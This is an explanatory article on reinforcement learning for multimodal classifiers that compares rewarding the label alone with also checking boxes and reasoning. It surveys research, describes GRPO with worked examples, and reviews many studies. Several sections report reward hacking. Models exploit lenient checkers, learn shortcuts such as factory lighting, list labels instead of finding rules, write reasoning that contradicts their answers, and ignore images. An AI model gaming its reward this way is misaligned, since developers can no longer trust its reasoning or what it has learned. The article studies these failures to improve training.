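# Reinforcement learning for multimodal language models: rewarding the label alone or also checking the stated evidence

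## How a multimodal model is trained on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores a language model's answers against known correct results, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers first used it for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a result with very little computation. Since early 2025 they have also applied it to multimodal models, which are language models that take images, video or audio along with text and answer in text. They often use it for classification, where the model receives, say, a photograph of a machine part, writes some reasoning, and ends with a label such as "defective".

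A program can easily check the label, but a response often also includes stated evidence, such as the position of the defect, the seconds of a video that look forged, or a list of cues that support the verdict. A developer can reward the correct label alone or make the reward depend on the evidence too. Checking the evidence usually requires reference annotations, which many datasets lack, and researchers disagree on whether rewarding it improves classification or only produces explanations that score better.

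### What goes in and what comes out

Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, has a typical design with three parts, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token (a token is the unit a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one). The third part is an ordinary language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the preceding version, Qwen2.5-VL, explains that the vectors for the image patches enter the language model's context and are treated the same way as the vectors for words. For video, Qwen3-VL also puts a written timestamp before each group of frames.

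The model outputs text, one token at a time. To point at something, it has to write four coordinates for a box or two times for an interval. A box is therefore part of the text the model generates, not a measurement of what the network attended to.

A prompt with a fixed answer format is enough to turn such a model into a classifier. In *Visual-RFT*, an early application of RLVR to image recognition, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told the model that the picture contained a plant and asked for the species. The model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and the species name between another. Their prompt for finding objects also asked for boxes with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 1000.

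Suppose the photograph shows a metal part with a scratch. The model must answer "defective" or "sound". If it answers "defective", it must also draw a box around the alleged defect. An inspector has recorded the correct label and a reference box around the scratch, with opposite corners at (620, 300) and (780, 360). Here are three responses the model might give, all with their tags in order.

| Response | Reasoning, in short | Label | Box | Label right? | Overlap with the reference box |
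|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A thin bright line crosses the surface | defective | (630, 300) to (790, 360), on the scratch | yes | 0.88 |
| B | A pale patch suggests damage | defective | (100, 700) to (260, 760), on a reflection | yes | 0 |
| C | The surface looks even | sound | none | no | none to measure |

The overlap in the last column is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Response A's box shares 9,000 square units with the inspector's box, and together they cover 10,200, so the IoU is 0.88. IoU also works for time intervals, with seconds in place of area.

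### What the program pays for

Most rewards of this kind have two parts, one for a correct answer and one for the format. The model earns the format reward by putting its reasoning and label between the prescribed tags, so that the program can find the label and score it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, began with a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions and tended to write HTML code. It scored 0.16% on questions about depth, such as which of two objects is nearer the camera. A score so far below chance suggests unreadable answers more than an inability to judge depth. After training with one point for each part of the reward, the model scored 54% on the same questions.

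The other part pays for the label. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VidForensics-M1*, a study of detectors for AI-generated video, write the usual combination as

R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · R_label

where R_label is 1 for the right class and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. This is a label-only reward. Developers vary the details. Some add the two parts with equal weight, and the Qwen team leaves out the format reward because its prompts already secure the format. The core has hardly changed since 2025: *TARS* (2026) pays for an exact match with the true class name once the program has normalised the predicted text, and *Visual-RFT++* (2026) still adds accuracy and format.

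The formula has no term for the reasoning or the box, so responses A and B above earn the same reward. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains models to verify images, likewise notes that the accuracy reward in its own baseline supervises only the decision.

An evidence-checking reward depends on both the label and whether the stated evidence is correct, so A can receive a higher reward than B. Either a rule or a model can check the evidence. A rule-based check uses a fixed computation, such as the IoU in the table, to compare the evidence with a reference annotation. A model judge is a second model that reads the response and scores it. Developers use one when no rule works, for example to decide whether "a pale patch suggests damage" means the same as an inspector's written note.

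A rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording. The Qwen team uses judge models partly because they accept valid responses in unusual forms. But a judge has weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains that the company kept learned reward models out of its reasoning tasks because they proved open to reward hacking at large scale. In reward hacking, a model raises its reward without doing the intended task any better. Liu, Lu and their co-authors add that text explanations can introduce model errors twice, because one model writes the reference explanation and another compares the response with it. A rule avoids both sources of error, but it works only for evidence that it can measure.

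### One training step

The standard method for training the model on these scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each photograph, the current model writes several responses, called a group. The responses differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Zhou and colleagues used groups of 8, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16.

The program scores every response in the group. Each score then becomes an advantage, the number that decides whether training raises or lowers the probability of that response, and by how much:

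A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

R_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in its group. Suppose the model writes eight responses about the scratched part, five labeling it "defective" and three "sound". A correct label gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each "defective" response then has an advantage of about +0.77, and each "sound" response about −1.29. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, and the others would each have about −0.38. Training therefore reinforces a correct response more strongly when few others in its group are correct.

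The advantages depend only on how rewards differ within the group. Setting the reward for a right answer to 10 instead of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a format reward that every response earns cancels out. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. So if all eight responses say "defective", the model learns nothing from that photograph under a label-only reward, however much the boxes differ. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO with the same advantage formula, discards groups that are all right or all wrong and samples more until the batch is full.

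Training then adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of a response with a positive advantage become more probable and those of a response with a negative advantage become less probable. In the usual version, every token in a response has the same advantage. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *ASTERISM*, a study of questions about several images, that the update therefore does not distinguish the tokens that led to the reward from the rest. In response B, the wrong coordinates get the same advantage of +0.77 as the right label.

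Clipping and a drift penalty limit how much a single step changes the model. Clipping limits how much credit the method gives for moving a token's probability away from its old value. With the common limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further credit for rising above 0.012 in that step. The penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, though some methods, including *DAPO*, leave it out.

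Then the cycle starts again with new responses from the updated model. In the *DeepSeek-R1* work, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone went through 10,400 such steps, each with 32 questions and 512 responses. This training required questions, correct answers and a program to check the responses against those answers, but no examples of good reasoning to copy.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a first stage

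Reinforcement learning can only select among responses the model already produces. If no response in any group places a box on the scratch, the reward for correct boxes is never given. The Qwen team faced the same limit more generally. Before reinforcement learning, it sampled 16 responses to each multimodal question and discarded the questions that no response had answered correctly.

Many developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written examples. For the metal part, an example would contain the photograph, some brief reasoning, a box and the label. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 works, describes training on demonstrations before rewards as the normal sequence for RLVR. Qwen3-VL's supervised stage used about 1.2 million samples. DeepSeek used only thousands of examples in its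 first stage, which it added because the version trained without them wrote hard-to-read reasoning that mixed English and Chinese.

The first stage can also reduce performance. In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned instruction-tuned multimodal models on reasoning copied from a stronger model before applying GRPO. The models performed 12.7% worse on average than with GRPO alone. The researchers think the models had learned to imitate the look of careful reasoning, including its hesitations, and explored less afterwards. They tested mainly on mathematical problems, so the figure does not apply directly to a classifier, whose reasoning is usually much shorter. The result still matters when comparing rewards, because two models may differ in what they learned to imitate before reinforcement learning began.

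### History

GRPO and RLVR come from separate projects. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics, with 64 responses per question, but took its rewards from a learned model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named RLVR and gave a fixed reward for an answer that a program could confirm and none otherwise. It trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO derives. PPO trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the average reward of the group of responses instead. *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based rewards in January 2025. The accuracy of its version without supervised fine-tuning rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

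Within weeks, researchers applied the recipe to images. Chen, Li and colleagues tried it on counting and geometry in their R1-V project. They found that it generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to unfamiliar data, though supervised fine-tuning sometimes did better on data like the training set. An early classification study, *Visual-RFT* by Liu, Sun and their co-authors, rewarded a small model for giving the right class name in the right format. With one training image per class, roughly a hundred in all, this raised the model's average accuracy on flowers, pets, aircraft and cars from 56.0% to 80.3%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 51.7%. With 16 images per class, reinforcement learning reached 85.3% and supervised fine-tuning reached 64.0%.

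Scoring the label and the evidence together predates all of these methods. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of 185,445 claims for automatic fact-checking against Wikipedia. A system had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, it also had to return the sentences that justified its verdict, and a right label counted as wrong without a correct set of sentences. The paper's best system scored 50.91% on labels alone and 31.87% with the evidence required, so more than a third of its right labels came without the right evidence.

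*FEVER* also measured how complete its reference evidence was. Annotators with no time limit searched all of Wikipedia for sentences bearing on a sample of the claims, and the regular annotators had recorded only 72% of the evidence this search found. A system could therefore cite a valid sentence and have it marked as an error, which lowers its score in a benchmark but would train the model away from valid evidence if used as a reward.

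## What a label-only reward reinforces

Under a label-only reward, the reasoning a model writes affects training only through the label it leads to. The GRPO update shows why. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives it as a sum over all the tokens in a group, which in simplified notation is

update = Σ_i A_i · Σ_t ∇ log p(token t of response i)

The advantage A_i multiplies the term ∇ log p, which is the change to the model's weights that would raise a token's probability fastest. Because A_i is outside the inner sum, every token in a response gets the same credit. Leaving aside any format reward, the label alone determines the amount.

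In the example of the scratched metal part, five of the eight responses said "defective". If two of those five described the scratch and the other three cited a reflection as the defect, every word in all five would still get an advantage of +0.77, including the words about the reflection. If one of the three "sound" responses described the scratch accurately but dismissed it as dirt, the accurate description would get −1.29 along with the mistake.

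*AD-FM* (Liao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a study of industrial inspection, uses the term "spurious correctness" for cases where a model reports a defect but refers to an irrelevant region. Cho and colleagues describe the same problem in questions about several images, where an answer based on one image earns the same reward as an answer that combines them. *VeriGate* (2026) makes a similar objection to equal credit in long mathematical reasoning, where only a few steps may decide the answer.

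### Groups that teach nothing

A group whose labels are all right or all wrong produces no update. If a model labels a photograph correctly with probability q, the chance of such a group among eight answers is q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. That chance is below 1% at q = 0.5, but 43% at q = 0.9 and 66% at q = 0.95.

A model's average accuracy doesn't show how many groups are informative. Before training, the model that Liao and colleagues used was right on 51% of photographs across four inspection datasets. At that accuracy, nearly every group would be informative if the model's answers varied on every photograph, but none would be if it always labeled half of the photographs correctly and the other half wrongly. Liao and colleagues consider binary labels especially prone to uniform groups because there are only two possible answers.

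If the developer replaces groups whose responses all earn the same reward, as in *DAPO*, a photograph that the model always labels correctly drops out of training, even if the model always wrongly cites a reflection as its evidence. A reward that also scores the evidence can still rank the responses in such a group.

### Why the label can still improve the reasoning

Reasoning can still improve on average when every part of a response receives equal credit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that it will improve under two assumptions. Their theorem is the best argument for rewarding the label without checking the evidence.

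They divide responses into those whose reasoning is valid, meaning logically accurate and complete, and those whose reasoning is flawed. Three quantities describe the model on a given question:

- p is the share of responses with valid reasoning.
- α is the probability that valid reasoning ends in the right answer.
- β is the probability that flawed reasoning ends in the right answer.

The first assumption, called "logical coherence", is that α is greater than β. The second is that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values, and that its rewards are not all equal. Under these assumptions, the expected advantage is positive for valid reasoning and negative for flawed reasoning by the theorem, so updates raise p.

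The proof is short. A response with valid reasoning earns α on average and one with flawed reasoning earns β, so the average reward of the group is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting this mean and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives

expected advantage of valid reasoning = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

expected advantage of flawed reasoning = −p(α − β) / σ

Since each reward is 0 or 1, σ is the square root of μ(1 − μ). The signs of both advantages depend only on whether α exceeds β. The program doesn't check the reasoning, but valid reasoning earns more reward because it leads to the right answer more often. The effect is strongest when valid reasoning is rare and always gives the right answer, while other reasoning never does. For example, with α = 1, β = 0 and p = 0.2, the advantage of valid reasoning is +2.

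Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, extend the argument to single tokens. They show that with large groups, the average push on a token is proportional to how much that token changes the probability of a right final answer. One response cannot show which of its words helped, but over many responses, helpful words appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, and the credit for words that make no difference cancels out. This answers part of the objection in *VeriGate*, although the cancellation takes many samples and real groups are small.

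If a model writes its box after its label, the box cannot change whether the label is right, so on average a label-only reward doesn't push the coordinates towards or away from the scratch. If the model writes the box first, the reward improves the box only to the extent that a better box makes the right label more likely. When the model can recognise the scratch without the box, the reward does little to improve where it draws the box.

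### Measuring valid reasoning with CoT-Pass@K

Wen and colleagues proposed their theorem in a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. The usual measure was Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is right. Trained models beat their base models at K = 1, but the base models often caught up with enough attempts. Some researchers concluded that training only made existing solutions easier to sample. Wen and colleagues objected that Pass@K also counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. In one of their examples, a competition problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, made another error about where its diagonals meet, and still got the correct answer, 480.

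Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), that is, the written reasoning, are both correct. If G sampled responses include D that pass both tests, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Pass@K has the same formula with the number of right answers in place of D. For the metal part, five of eight responses have the right label and two of them also describe the scratch. Pass@2 is therefore 0.89 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.46.

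The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with a version trained by the DAPO method. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of thought three times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the base model caught up under Pass@K as K grew, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. This advantage was much less clear on two easier problem sets, which the base model could already solve within a few attempts. The trained model had no advantage on a set with many physics questions, a subject outside the training data.

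The researchers also repeated the training themselves and tracked it step by step. The share of correct answers that had valid reasoning rose from the start, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within 20 steps. These results match what the theorem predicts for mathematics, provided the judge can tell valid from flawed reasoning.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested that condition. The researchers took 720 correctly answered solutions, damaged them in controlled ways, and gave them to three judge models, including the original one. The original judge accepted 90% of the undamaged solutions. When the researchers changed a number in the middle of the reasoning, it accepted 92%. When they changed only the final answer, it still accepted 71%. The two larger judges rejected most wrong answers but also missed the altered numbers. The researchers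 also found that the metric now adds little, since the gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 4.1 points for current models, compared with 19.7 for models of the Qwen2.5 generation.

The audit weakens the evidence that reasoning improved as much as the AIME curves suggest, but it does not affect the theorem, which is algebra and does not rely on a judge. The judge may still have caught the gross errors that separated the two models, since mistaking a rhombus for a square is a larger error than altering a single number.

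The theorem also applies only to the questions used in training, and Pang and Wang give an example of what can happen on other questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find inputs that would make a short program produce a given output, and rewarded only correct inputs. On tasks like those in training, the model derived its answers step by step in 85% of responses and was about 90% accurate. On three of four harder test sets, it derived its answers less than half the time and otherwise tried strings by brute force. Its accuracy on the hardest set was 6%. Mixing in training tasks with exactly one correct input almost doubled the use of derivation on the harder sets. Pang and Wang explain that a single correct solution widens the difference in credit between good and bad strategies.

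### What changes when there are only a few labels

The mathematical evidence comes from problems on which flawed reasoning seldom produces the right number. A classifier chooses from a short list, so β is much higher. The formulas above show how this affects training. In the table, 20% of responses use valid reasoning, which gives the right answer 95% of the time. Only β changes between the rows. The last column gives the chance that all eight responses in a group get the same reward.

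| β | What it might represent | Advantage, valid reasoning | Advantage, flawed reasoning | Right answers with flawed reasoning | Groups without variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | an open numerical answer | +1.84 | −0.46 | 8% | 16% |
| 10% | a guess among ten classes | +1.53 | −0.38 | 30% | 8% |
| 50% | a guess between two classes | +0.73 | −0.18 | 68% | 2% |
| 90% | a shortcut that works on the training data | +0.14 | −0.03 | 79% | 47% |
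| 99% | a nearly perfect shortcut | −0.24 | +0.06 | 81% | 86% |

With two classes, about two thirds of the responses that training reinforces contain flawed reasoning. Training still favours valid reasoning, because it penalises flawed responses that guess wrong, but the effect is weaker. The difference in advantage between valid and flawed responses is 2.30 for the open answer, 0.91 for the two-way label and 0.17 for the 90% shortcut, so the incentive to reason validly is about a thirteenth as strong with the shortcut as with the open answer.

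Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same expression for a different problem, a checker that sometimes misjudges answers. In their model, the difference between the advantages of good and bad responses is J/σ, where J is the rate at which the checker accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If one treats the label as an imperfect test of the reasoning, J is α − β. The model predicts that performance improves when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and worsens when J is negative. Rad and colleagues confirmed this change of direction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards.

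Their model also predicts that a small positive J only slows training, without changing the final result. That would be good news for two-way labels, but the last column of the table gives reason to doubt it. With a 90% shortcut, nearly half the groups carry no signal at the start, and the proportion grows as accuracy rises. In Wen and colleagues' own run, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time after 180 steps, yet a substantial fraction of those right answers still had flawed reasoning, which a group with only right answers cannot correct.

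### When the shortcut pays better

Once β exceeds α, training favours the shortcut. Suppose a factory photographed nearly all its defective parts under one lamp and its intact parts under another. A model that judges by the lighting might be right 99% of the time, and one that looks for scratches 95% of the time. The label-only reward then teaches the model to judge by the lighting. A shortcut only has to be more accurate than valid reasoning, so training can favour a less accurate shortcut when the images are hard. If the scratches are so faint that careful inspection finds only 80% of them, a shortcut that works 85% of the time is enough. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their first assumption can fail in this way, and that training may then reinforce biases the model acquired earlier.

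β can also rise during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers close to the correct value. The models learned to come close, so by about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, and progress stalled. When the checker instead accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output, and their accuracy fell to almost zero. The comparison is imperfect because a correct label check never accepts a wrong label, but a model can learn during training which features predict the label, and β then rises in much the same way.

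*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, describes a case closer to classification. In a logic benchmark, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. Models trained with RLVR listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

An imperfect reward does not always have this effect. The survey also reports that in the experiments with trigger words, the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined real software tests that accepted some incorrect programs, and found no increase in those programs during training in any of three model families. The tests still accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones, so J was positive. Training reinforces a shortcut only if the model can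 find it and it earns more reward than doing the task properly.

### The number of classes and the strength of the shortcut

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split β into two parts:

β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing. The remaining term, s, is how often the model picks the right option for a systematic but invalid reason, for example because the other options are obviously wrong. Adding options reduces only the guessing term. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, notes that complex multiple-choice questions often had simple answers that a model could guess, and the reward then reinforced whatever reasoning came with a correct guess.

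Guo and colleagues found that going from two options to ten cut the share of responses that earned a reward despite flawed reasoning from 24.1% to 9.5%. Replacing weak wrong options with more tempting ones cut it from 26.0% to 11.0% on a set of medical questions. They also trained models on two-option questions and tested them with ten options. One model scored 39.9% when its training questions paired the right answer with the least tempting wrong option, and 47.0% when they used the most tempting one. The researchers concluded that two-option questions can train a model well if the wrong option is strong, and that the number of options matters less than developers had assumed. Part of the apparent benefit of training with ten options came from matching the format of the test.

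In multimodal tasks, the shortcut is often to answer without using all the images. Cho and colleagues examined 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks meant to test reasoning across several images, and found that one image, or the question text alone, was enough to answer 24.2% of them. Models also relied on single images when one was not enough. On the remaining questions, 75% to 85% of three models' wrong answers repeated an answer the model gave when it saw only one image, compared with about half expected by chance. Further training helped little, as 22 public variants of one model, most of them trained with reinforcement learning, improved by at most 1.6 points on questions that need more than one image.

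A label-only reward is better at discouraging faulty reasoning when there are more classes and when shortcuts are worse at predicting the label in the training data. If a task allows only two verdicts, "defective" and "sound", developers can still weaken a shortcut, for instance by photographing all the parts under the same lamp so that lighting doesn't predict the label.

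## What happens to reasoning and to the use of the image under answer-only training

A model rewarded only for its answers can generate reasoning that a metal part is sound and then label the part "defective". If the inspector's label is also "defective", the response receives the full reward. Every token gets the same credit, so training reinforces the contradictory reasoning along with the label. Researchers measure how common such responses are by using a judge model to check whether the reasoning and the final answer agree. They call this agreement consistency, and it does not depend on whether the reasoning or the answer is true. In other experiments, researchers remove the image during training or testing to measure how much of a model's accuracy depends on it.

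Nearly all of these measurements come from question answering about diagrams, charts and videos, where each image has its own question. A classifier gets the same question every time, and this difference matters a lot for some of the results.

### Reasoning that leads to a different answer

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL, a collection of image questions, rewarding only the final answer. Throughout training, they tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks in mathematics and general subjects. Between steps 60 and 140, the share of responses whose reasoning did not match their answer rose from 6% to 19%.

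Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6% over the full run, but the share of responses that were both correct and inconsistent also rose, from 1.7% to 6.2%. Jia and colleagues subtract this share from accuracy to get reliability-conditioned accuracy, which barely changed, from 47.3% before training to 47.4% after. It had reached about 51% after 20 to 30 steps and then declined, which a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed.

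Training on answers alone does not always increase inconsistency. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems without images, inconsistency on the five image benchmarks fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, and accuracy still rose by almost three points. In the same comparison, the model trained on ViRL gave 8.2% inconsistent responses, less than half the figure from the main experiment. They do not explain why the two ViRL figures differ, so it is clearer that training on ViRL increases inconsistency than by how much.

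Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found a smaller decline in consistency. They applied GRPO, using 9,200 questions about images and videos, to a model that had already learned to write out its reasoning through supervised fine-tuning. Consistency fell by 3.9 points on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, and by 2.6 points on MMVU, which tests video understanding. Human experts who read 50 responses from each benchmark also found a decline, but of only three responses on one and two on the other.

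*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest consistency among the 7-billion-parameter models in these studies. In its benchmark, SEED-Bench-R1, the model is given a first-person video of an everyday task and must identify which action should come next. Standard GRPO raised accuracy from 38.4% to 52.3% on videos like those in training, but only 57.9% of responses were consistent. In one inconsistent response, the model reasoned that the next step was to move a ball to the golf tee and then answered "hit ball with club". The paper gives no consistency rate for the untrained model, so the 57.9% figure does not show how much of the inconsistency came from training.

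Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, collected about 719,000 responses from four Qwen models early, midway and late in training. Inconsistency persisted throughout and often grew. It was lowest on perception tasks, which include classification and questions about where things are, and higher on mathematics and puzzles. Cao and colleagues think this is because a model can often read the answer to a perception question directly from the image. Of the tasks in this group of studies, the perception tasks are the closest to labeling a photograph.

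The table gives the share of inconsistent responses for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which all four studies used. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Test | Before answer-only training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | five benchmarks, multiple-choice questions | 5.9% | 20.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | five benchmarks, open questions | 1.8% | 14.7% |
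| Huang and colleagues | MathVista | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | MMVU | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | SEED-Bench-R1 | – | 42.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | CVBench (perception) | – | 8.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | PuzzleVQA (visual puzzles) | – | 16.3% |

The rows are hard to compare because the judges applied different standards. Chen and colleagues asked whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer, which is stricter than asking whether it reached the same conclusion. Cao and colleagues counted reasoning with no recognisable conclusion as inconsistent. By that standard, all of their smallest model's responses on PuzzleVQA were inconsistent, although 51% of its answers were right. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write incomplete or empty reasoning.

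The studies also differ on which part of an inconsistent response tends to be wrong. Cao and colleagues found that the final answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning, as we would expect if the model could reach the answer without the reasoning. Huang and colleagues examined Video-R1, an earlier video model, on MMVU and found that 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had the reverse. An answer-only reward misjudges the reasoning in both cases, because it rewards wrong reasoning that comes with a right answer and gives no reward to correct reasoning that comes with a wrong one.

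### Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answer

Several methods reward consistency without checking any evidence. Chen and colleagues keep a second copy of the model that is updated slowly during training. For each response with a right answer, they give this copy the video, the question and the reasoning, and measure the probability it assigns to the answer. The response gets a bonus if this probability is at least about as high as the average for right answers in its group. With this method, consistency rose from 57.9% to 82.4%, and accuracy on the least familiar videos rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. They also removed the drift penalty, which alone raised consistency to 70.0%, about half of the total improvement.

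Huang and colleagues shuffle the answer options, give the model its own reasoning back, and ask it to answer again. They give the highest reward to reasoning that leads to the right option both times. This training raised consistency above its level before GRPO on both benchmarks, and average accuracy on three video benchmarks was 2.2 points higher than with GRPO alone. The check targets models that learn to prefer a letter or a position in the list. It would help less with a classifier that writes out the name of a class.

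Self-Consistency Sampling, which Wang, Xu and colleagues proposed in 2025, alters the image slightly, cuts the reasoning off partway, and lets the model finish it several times. Reasoning that keeps leading to the same answer gets more weight in training. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by up to 7.7 points.

A consistency reward can also dominate training. Cao and colleagues trained a small text classifier to judge whether reasoning supports an answer. Adding its score directly to the reward reduced inconsistency on CVBench from 8.1% to 1.2%, but also reduced accuracy from 77.8% to 76.1%. Late in training, most responses in a group are equally correct, so differences in consistency determine the advantages. Cao and colleagues therefore calculate separate advantages for the task and for consistency, and add them with chosen weights. This gave 78.2% accuracy and 7.4% inconsistency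 on CVBench, hardly different from standard training. The benefit was larger on MathVision, a set of harder mathematical problems, where accuracy rose from 13.0% to 17.0% and inconsistency fell by almost half.

Jia and colleagues leave the reward for wrong answers at zero and redistribute the reward among right ones. A judge model reads all the right-answer responses to a question together and ranks them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. Each response earns one point for every response ranked below it and half a point for every tie. The program divides these points by the number of comparisons, subtracts the average score of the right-answer responses, and adds the result to the original reward of 1. If the judge ranks one of four responses first, two equal second and one last, their rewards become 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The model can therefore still learn from a group in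 which every answer is right, provided the judge finds a difference in reasoning quality.

This Groupwise Ranking Reward produced a reliability-conditioned accuracy of 54.7%, compared with 47.4% for answer-only training, and an ordinary accuracy of 55.9%, compared with 53.6%. When the same judge scored each response separately, reliability-conditioned accuracy was 52.3%. Ranking may work better partly because its rewards are more consistent. When Jia and colleagues ran both methods four times on the same responses, the rewards from ranking varied 38% less.

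None of these rewards compares the reasoning with a reference annotation, and the judge that Jia and colleagues used had no access to the image. In the example of the scratched part, suppose one response describes the scratch and another describes a reflection as damage. Both support the label "defective", so both are consistent. A judge that reads only text cannot determine which mark is a scratch, and might rate the false description higher if it is more detailed.

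A model can also become more consistent by following mistaken reasoning to a wrong answer. When Cao and colleagues replaced their text classifier with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, inconsistency on CVBench fell further, from 7.4% to 6.0%. But the share of responses that were consistent and wrong rose from 19.0% to 22.1%, and accuracy dropped by almost three points.

### Taking the image away

*Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on image questions and then tested it without the images on six benchmarks, most of them mathematical. Removing the images lowered the average accuracy of the GRPO-trained model only from 62.0% to 58.3%, and raised that of the DAPO-trained model from 55.8% to 56.3%. On MathVista, replacing the real images with blank ones raised the DAPO-trained model's accuracy by 3.5 points.

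One question was how many items in a bar chart had sold fewer than five units in at least one store. Without the chart, the model invented sales figures for each item and gave the right answer, 2. Gao and colleagues conclude that answer-only training produces "blind reasoners". But they did not test the untrained model without images, so they cannot tell how much of the problem training caused. Some questions could also be answered from the text alone, such as one about ammonia synthesis that requires only general chemistry.

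*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems. Training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score by 23.8 points when it was tested with the images, but by only 3.6 points when it was tested without them, so the trained model did need the image on this benchmark.

They then trained the same model with a plain gray canvas in place of every picture. Tested with real images, it still gained 12.5 points, about half as much as with normal training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way achieved 78% of its normal gain. Finding out whether the improvement came from the images requires training without them, because testing without them shows only whether the answers depend on them.

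In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same in physics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems chosen because they required the picture, once normally and once with every picture blacked out. On test problems presented only as an image, accuracy rose from 6.4% to 10.8% with normal training and to 13.0% with black images. To find out what the model had learned from, they deleted more and more of the training text. With black images, the gain on MathVerse, a visual mathematics benchmark, shrank from about 27 points when a quarter of the text was deleted to nearly zero when all of it was deleted. Most of the improvement had come from the wording, the answer options and the usual ways of solving such problems.

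An ordinary classifier has less opportunity to predict the label from the text alone. If the prompt for every photograph is "Is this part defective?", the text contains no information about the particular part, and a model without the image can do no better than always give the most common label. A model with the image can still use shortcuts in it, such as the lighting in the factory. With memes and factual claims, however, each image comes with its own text, which may reveal the label.

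With few labels, an image-removal test also has to allow for guessing. Suppose a classifier with two equally common classes scores 90% with the image and 60% without it. It appears to keep two thirds of its accuracy, but 50% is what guessing would achieve. Ye and colleagues correct for this with

share retained = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

which gives 25% here. The correction changed their view of two benchmarks on which an untrained model had seemed equally independent of the image. The uncorrected shares were 83% for BLINK and 85% for MathVerse, and the corrected ones were 27% and 66%.

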